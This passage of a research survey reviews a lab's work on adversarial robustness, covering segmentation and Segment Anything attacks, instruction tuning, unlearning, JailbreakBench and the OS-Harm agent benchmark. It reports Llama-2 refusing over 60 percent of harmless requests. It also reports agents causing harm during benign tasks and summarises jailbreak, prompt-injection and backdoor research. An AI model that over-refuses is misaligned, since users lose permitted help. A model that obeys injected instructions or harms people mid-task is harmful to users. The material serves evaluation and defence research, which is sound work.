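Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), from the University of Szeged, posed the strongest challenge to these results in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. They were suspicious of defences that seemed to gain robustness with almost no drop in clean accuracy. They ran ten attacks on 22 supposedly robust models, including Croce's "Tiny" and "Small", and kept the most damaging result for each image. Four of the attacks came from the 2023 version of SEA, which did not yet include the loss aimed at mIoU.

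Halmosi and colleagues confirmed that DDC-AT does not work. Every model trained on half clean and half perturbed images fell to almost zero on every score. At 8/255, Croce's Tiny model kept 71.8 percent pixel accuracy and his Small model 70.6 percent. Halmosi and colleagues call Croce's models the best they examined.

For these two models the extra attacks added little. Tiny kept 71.7 percent accuracy and 34.6 percent mIoU under SEA alone, and 71.8 and 32.8 percent under all ten attacks together. These scores are not exactly comparable because the two tests scaled the images differently. The disagreement is mainly about how to measure the attacks' effect.

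Halmosi and colleagues argue that pooling pixels across the test set hides the loss of small objects. Suppose one image shows a bird of 100,000 pixels, which the model segments perfectly, and another shows a bird of 1,000 pixels, which the model misses entirely under attack. The pooled IoU for birds is 100,000/101,000, or 99 percent. Averaging the two images' IoUs gives 50 percent, which better reflects that the attack succeeded on one of the two images.

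They therefore also computed mIoU for each image and averaged the results. On foreground pixels alone, the attack lowered Tiny's image-wise score from 42.29 to 7.31 percent and its pooled score from 79.68 to 43.14 percent. They concluded that the model's robustness on large objects comes at the expense of small ones, and they showed examples in which the attacked model misses small birds but still segments most of a large one.

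Pixel accuracy is a poor guide here because it makes Tiny look much more robust than it is. Tiny scores 71.8 percent under attack, but a model that labelled everything as background would score 74 percent, since background makes up that share of the pixels in the PASCAL-VOC validation set. Unlike that model, Tiny still labels 53 percent of foreground pixels correctly.

The image-wise score has a problem too. The weakest of the ten attacks barely changed Tiny's pixel accuracy, which fell from 92.75 to 92.37 percent, yet the image-wise mIoU over all pixels fell from 74.07 to 20.02. Lost objects can hardly account for such a fall when so few pixels changed, but stray pixels may. If an image contains only a dog and background, and the model assigns a few pixels to each of eight absent classes, those classes could add eight zeros to the average and lower a nearly perfect score to about 20 percent.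 Halmosi and colleagues do not discuss this. Their examples make the bias against small objects believable, but the drop to 7.31 probably exaggerates it.

They also tested only at 8/255, twice the radius that Croce and colleagues used in training, so it is unclear how many small objects the models still segment correctly at 4/255. Both papers appeared at ECCV 2024, and Croce and colleagues do not address the critique in theirs.

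### Later benchmarks and defences

SEA has not become a standard test the way AutoAttack did. The largest segmentation benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, covers 76 models but uses 20 steps of PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD. It includes PIR-AT only in a table of results from earlier papers.

A stronger attack would make little difference for most of the benchmark, because almost all the models already fail completely at 8/255. It matters more for models that seem to resist attacks, such as Mask2Former, which looked slightly more robust than the rest after 20 steps of PGD. With 40 steps at a smaller radius, 2/255, it kept 0.35 percent mIoU while a rival kept 3.8 percent, and the researchers concluded that Mask2Former was merely harder to attack. The same table of earlier figures lists DDC-AT at 23 percent mIoU at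 8/255 after 10 steps of CosPGD. Croce and colleagues had measured 3.2 percent after 300 steps, and zero with SEA.

A newer defence has a similar weakness. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced EroSeg-AT in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, without using or mentioning SEA or PIR-AT. Like SEA's masked loss, EroSeg-AT's attack skips pixels that the model already misclassifies. It starts with correctly classified pixels where the model's confidence is below 80 percent, then gradually includes more confident ones, on the theory that errors will spread to neighbouring pixels. It also gives foreground pixels more weight than background pixels.

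Training against this attack brought small gains. A PASCAL-VOC model trained with seven attack steps kept 26.6 percent mIoU under 20-step PGD, compared with 25.1 for ordinary adversarial training. The same model had scored 39.9 under 10-step PGD, so its robustness was still falling quickly when the test ended. The 20-step attack also left an undefended model with 5.5 percent, whereas Halmosi and colleagues' ten attacks reduced such models to zero. Song and colleagues train on clean and perturbed images together, the kind of mixture that failed in the Szeged tests. EroSeg-AT's scores are best read as upper bounds until someone tests it with SEA or a comparable set of attacks.

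### Attacking Segment Anything

Some newer models, like Meta's Segment Anything (SAM), have no fixed list of classes. SAM takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outlines the object there. Earlier attacks on SAM optimised the perturbation for one prompt, so they often failed if the user clicked somewhere else.

In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein attacked only the image encoder, which processes the picture before any prompt. The attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the image's embedding furthest from its original position. FARE later trained an encoder to keep this kind of shift small. The attack needs no labels and no knowledge of what the user will ask.

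Croce and Hein tested SAM on 100 ADE20K images containing 589 objects, giving it one point inside each object. After 100 steps of APGD at a radius of only 1/255, the average IoU fell from 59.86 percent on clean images to 16.71 percent. At 8/255, it was 7.33 percent. Adding more points generally did not recover the objects. A slower mode of SAM, which also processes crops of the image, recovered some small objects until Croce and Hein also optimised the attack on random crops.

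They also built a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to any image. At small radii, it is much weaker than perturbations made for each image. The average IoU was 58.98 percent at 1/255, almost the same as without an attack, and 20.08 percent at 4/255. The universal pattern came close to the per-image perturbations only at 8/255, where the average IoU was 11.24 percent.

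Croce and Hein suggest that people could add such a pattern to photographs they post online to stop software from segmenting them automatically. For now, this would work only against a model whose encoder the user can access. When Croce and Hein applied SAM's universal pattern to SEEM, another promptable model, most of SEEM's predictions stayed the same even at 8/255.

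## What did Croce contribute to the lab's work on language models?

Croce co-wrote the lab's main language-model papers but led none of them. Hao Zhao, a master's student he supervised, is the first author of both papers on fine-tuning, and Croce is the third of four authors on each. Patrick Chao, Maksym Andriushchenko and two others share first authorship of JailbreakBench, a benchmark for chatbot safety, and Croce is fifth of 12. Thomas Kuntz is the first author of OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-using agents, and the publication index ML Anthology lists Croce fourth of seven.

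Author lists do not show who had which idea, so credit for these results belongs to the groups. None of the four papers is among the five "selected publications" on Croce's CV from this period, but they do continue a theme of his earlier work, since most of them examine whether a common test measures what researchers think it measures.

### Choosing training examples by length

A language model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The resulting base model encodes a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Instruction fine-tuning continues the training on pairs of instructions and good responses.

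One popular collection, Alpaca, has 52,000 such pairs generated by an OpenAI model. AlpaGasus keeps the roughly 9,000 that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest. LIMA has only 1,000 pairs, which its creators selected from online forums or wrote themselves. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a much simpler rule, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of these 3.5 out of 5, too low to be included in AlpaGasus.

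They fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on each collection and used GPT-4 to compare the answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA model on 46.3 percent of them, lost on 28.3 percent, and tied on the rest. All three models were weak chatbots by the standards of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model beats GPT-4-Turbo, the model trained on the longest responses scored 3.16 percent, compared with 2.74 for LIMA and 2.69 for the 1,000 top-rated Alpaca pairs.

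The results improved when GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the long responses to add detail and structure. Across three base models, the rewritten set beat LIMA 59.9 percent of the time and lost to it 20.2 percent of the time. Part of that margin comes from the rewriting, since the original long responses did not beat LIMA on the larger Llama-2-13B.

GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, so the new model might have won just by writing more. Length cannot explain its win over the LIMA model, whose answers were about as long. The Alpaca and AlpaGasus models wrote shorter answers, so Zhao and colleagues made them write at least 150 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 still rated the model trained on long responses higher. Forcing a model to write more may make its answers worse, but the result also held when the researchers used prompts to make the answers similar in length.

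They also collected 425 human judgements and asked people to ignore the length of the responses. People preferred the new model to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71 percent of the time. Length bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the human study did not include LIMA.

### Can examples in a prompt replace fine-tuning?

A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. URIAL, a method from Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, puts three sample questions and answers and a list of rules before the user's question. Lin's team reported that base models given this prompt did about as well as fine-tuned ones on the team's own benchmark.

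The same four EPFL researchers tested that claim in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10. The table compares base models that use URIAL with versions fine-tuned by the models' developers.

| Model | Question, URIAL | Question, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
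|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL does fairly well on the first question but much worse on the follow-up. Even on the first question, the examples contribute less to the score than they seem to. With the original URIAL settings, which make the model always pick the most probable next word and penalise repetition, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

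Adding more good examples raised the first-question score, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, although Llama-3.1-8B had room for more than 200. Adding three carefully chosen examples raised that model's score from 6.95 to 7.81, still below the fine-tuned version's 8.27.

That comparison favours fine-tuning, because the developers used far more data. With equal numbers of examples, prompting matched fine-tuning on Mistral up to about 50 examples and beat it on Llama-3.1-8B between 3 and 30. Fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompts on Llama. Fine-tuning was better at follow-up questions throughout, even though its training examples had none. Adding follow-ups to the prompt raised Llama's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, so part of prompting's weakness on these questions came from URIAL's choice of examples.

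### Does alignment training change only style?

LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its abilities from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. The EPFL results partly support this, because a thousand fine-tuning examples, or 30 in a prompt, make a model's answers much better even though they can hardly teach it much about the world.

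Training on the rewritten long responses also raised Llama-2-7B's average on tests of knowledge and reasoning from 53.1 to 56.4 percent, so the benefit goes beyond tone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model became better at using what it already knew. The gap between prompting and fine-tuning does not refute the hypothesis either, since a prompt may just be a weaker way to bring out the same abilities.

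*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) later made the hypothesis more precise by measuring how long a program must be to get good performance out of a given model. The program can need megabytes or gigabytes before post-training (the fine-tuning stages after pre-training), but less than a kilobyte is enough afterwards. On this account, post-training matters a great deal because it makes existing abilities easy to reach.

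The claim that post-training changes only style is too strong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that gains in reasoning may be less superficial than gains in style. *Represented but misread* (2026) links post-training to the loss of an ability, even though the models still represented the relevant information about the text. In some models, less of that information reached the point where they produce the answer. There is still good support for the view that post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge.

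### JailbreakBench as a measuring instrument

By 2024, researchers had published many text-only jailbreaks but had tested them with different requests, settings and definitions of success. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), from the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, introduced a common test in *JailbreakBench*. They built its leaderboard on RobustBench's code.

The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, 55 of them new, in ten categories, and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used donations. The harmless requests expose models that seem safe because they refuse too much. Llama-2 refused more than 60 percent of them, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9 percent.

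Each submission must state what access the attacker had to the model. Attackers may not change the developer's instructions to the model or write part of its answer. The benchmark also fixes the model settings and the length of answers so that they don't affect comparisons between attacks. The threat model is still looser than RobustBench's, because text has no equivalent of a maximum change per pixel.

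Submitters also share their "artefacts", meaning the prompts, the model's answers and the verdicts. Others can then check a result or rescore the old answers with a better judge. Publishing working jailbreaks carries some risk, but Chao and colleagues argue that most attack code was already public and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. They shared their results with leading AI companies before publication.

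As with image classifiers, a weak attack can make a language model look safe. Success rates against Llama-2 ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the attack. The first tests of defences reused prompts made for undefended models, so Chao and colleagues treat the success rates from those tests as lower bounds.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found that leading chatbots remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to each model. The three also placed first among 12 valid entries in a SaTML 2024 contest to find backdoors in language models, according to the *Competition Report* by Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024).

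### How reliable are the judges?

Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgment, whereas an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. To choose an automatic judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and added 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones. The experts agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time. The table compares six judges with the experts' majority vote.

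| Judge | Agreement (%) | Harmless answers flagged (%) | Harmful answers missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of fixed phrases | 56.0 | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0 | 9.0 | 60.9 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3 | 26.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

They chose Llama-3-70B as the judge because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time. They also barred attackers from using it, so that nobody could tune an attack to fool it.

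A judge that does well on one set of answers may do badly on another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people 78.3 percent of the time in this test. Mu (2026) measured 88.3 percent on a different dataset in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. The classifier's accuracy on answers to unmodified harmful requests ranged from 45 percent for one model to 58 percent for another in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

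The last result comes from an unusually hard test. The researchers collected 6,642 answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, but human labellers agreed on only 1,437. They then tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. The test leaves out the plain refusals that any judge recognises, so judges are more accurate in general than this result suggests. But attack success rates count only flagged answers, and an attack that produces many answers gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless one. Some reported success rates are therefore probably much too high.

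Evaluators can also undercount jailbreaks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that its evaluator missed 23.6 percent of true jailbreaks but had a false-positive rate below 3 percent in most areas. A developer relying on this evaluator would think a model safer than it is.

Mu also tested JailbreakBench's judging instructions and found that, on one dataset, their results matched human judgments less closely than those of the other methods. Their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers flagged, was 81.2 percent. JADES, which splits each request into parts and scores them separately, had 92.5 percent. Mu ran the instructions on a different model from the original judge's Llama-3-70B, so this is evidence against the instructions more than against the original judge.

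### OS-Harm and agents that use a computer

Judging a model is harder when it acts as well as talks. OS-Harm (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a desktop computer and covers three kinds of risk. In deliberate misuse, the user asks for something harmful. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent encounters. In model misbehaviour, the agent causes harm even though the user's request is harmless.

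In OS-Harm, an AI judge reads the record of each run. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used OS-Harm's 150 human-labelled runs to test whether a judge should also inspect the computer afterwards. People had labelled 61 of the 147 comparable runs harmful, so agents from 2025 or earlier often caused harm in these tests, but this is weak evidence about current agents.

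Their own judge caught 67 percent of the harmful runs from the record alone and 64 percent from the computer's final state alone. Counting a run as harmful if either method flagged it raised the share caught to 77 percent. Inspecting the computer caused 14 false alarms on 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 from reading the record. The inspection also often missed cases where an agent obeyed a harmful instruction but left no lasting change.

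Newer benchmarks suggest that agents remain unsafe. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) adopts OS-Harm's classification of harms but uses only harmless requests, such as forwarding a document that turns out to contain passwords. In one case, Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out a harmful task because the danger became apparent only along the way. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a 73.63 percent attack success rate for the coding agent Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-Coder. These benchmarks use different tasks from OS-Harm, so their results can't be used to measure progress since then.

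### Making a model forget

Croce's last language-model paper from this period came from Tübingen rather than the Lausanne lab. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) introduces JensUn, a method for removing chosen facts from a language model. The paper was posted in September 2025, a month before Croce moved to Aalto, and a later version lists Aalto as his affiliation.

JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions it should forget while keeping its original output probabilities on other questions. Both goals use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One of SEA's attacks on segmentation models uses the same measure, and Singh and colleagues cite the SEA paper.

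The formula for the first goal is the same as in SEA, with the next word of "No idea" in place of a pixel's true class. If the model gives that word probability q, the total size of the gradient over all word scores is

Jensen-Shannon: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

Kullback–Leibler: 2(1 − q)

At the start, the model is unlikely to answer "No idea." With q = 0.01, the Jensen-Shannon gradient is 0.046 and the Kullback–Leibler gradient is 1.98, about 43 times as large. Because the model still behaves like the original, the second goal has no gradient yet and can't offset a large first change. The small Jensen-Shannon gradient therefore protects the model's other abilities. In SEA, it stops an attacker from wasting effort on pixels that are already wrong.

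To test forgetting, Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. They asked each question in 15 wordings, with and without other questions beforehand, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. This worst-case rule resembles AutoAttack's. Llama-3.2-3B answered 76 percent of the questions correctly in at least one version before JensUn and none afterward. Its general answers stayed almost as good, with a win rate of 0.48 against the original model, where 0.5 means equal quality. The Kullback–Leibler version left 1 percent of the facts intact but lowered the win rate to 0.36.

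They then trained the models further to see whether the facts came back, using either unrelated data or the questions the models were supposed to remember. The table gives the percentage of "forgotten" questions that the models could answer. RMU is an earlier method that alters a model's internal representations.

| Method and unlearning steps | Before further training | After unrelated data | After remembered questions |
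|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler, 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU, 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn's strongest result depends on longer training. With the default 200 steps, nearly a quarter of the facts returned after training on the remembered questions, about as many as with RMU. Longer training did not help the other two methods.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten questions from two of the five topics. After 200 training steps, it could answer 5 percent of the questions on the other three topics, and after 1,000 it could answer 15 percent. The facts were therefore hard to recover but not gone. Singh and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not try conversations in which a user builds up to the forgotten fact over several questions.
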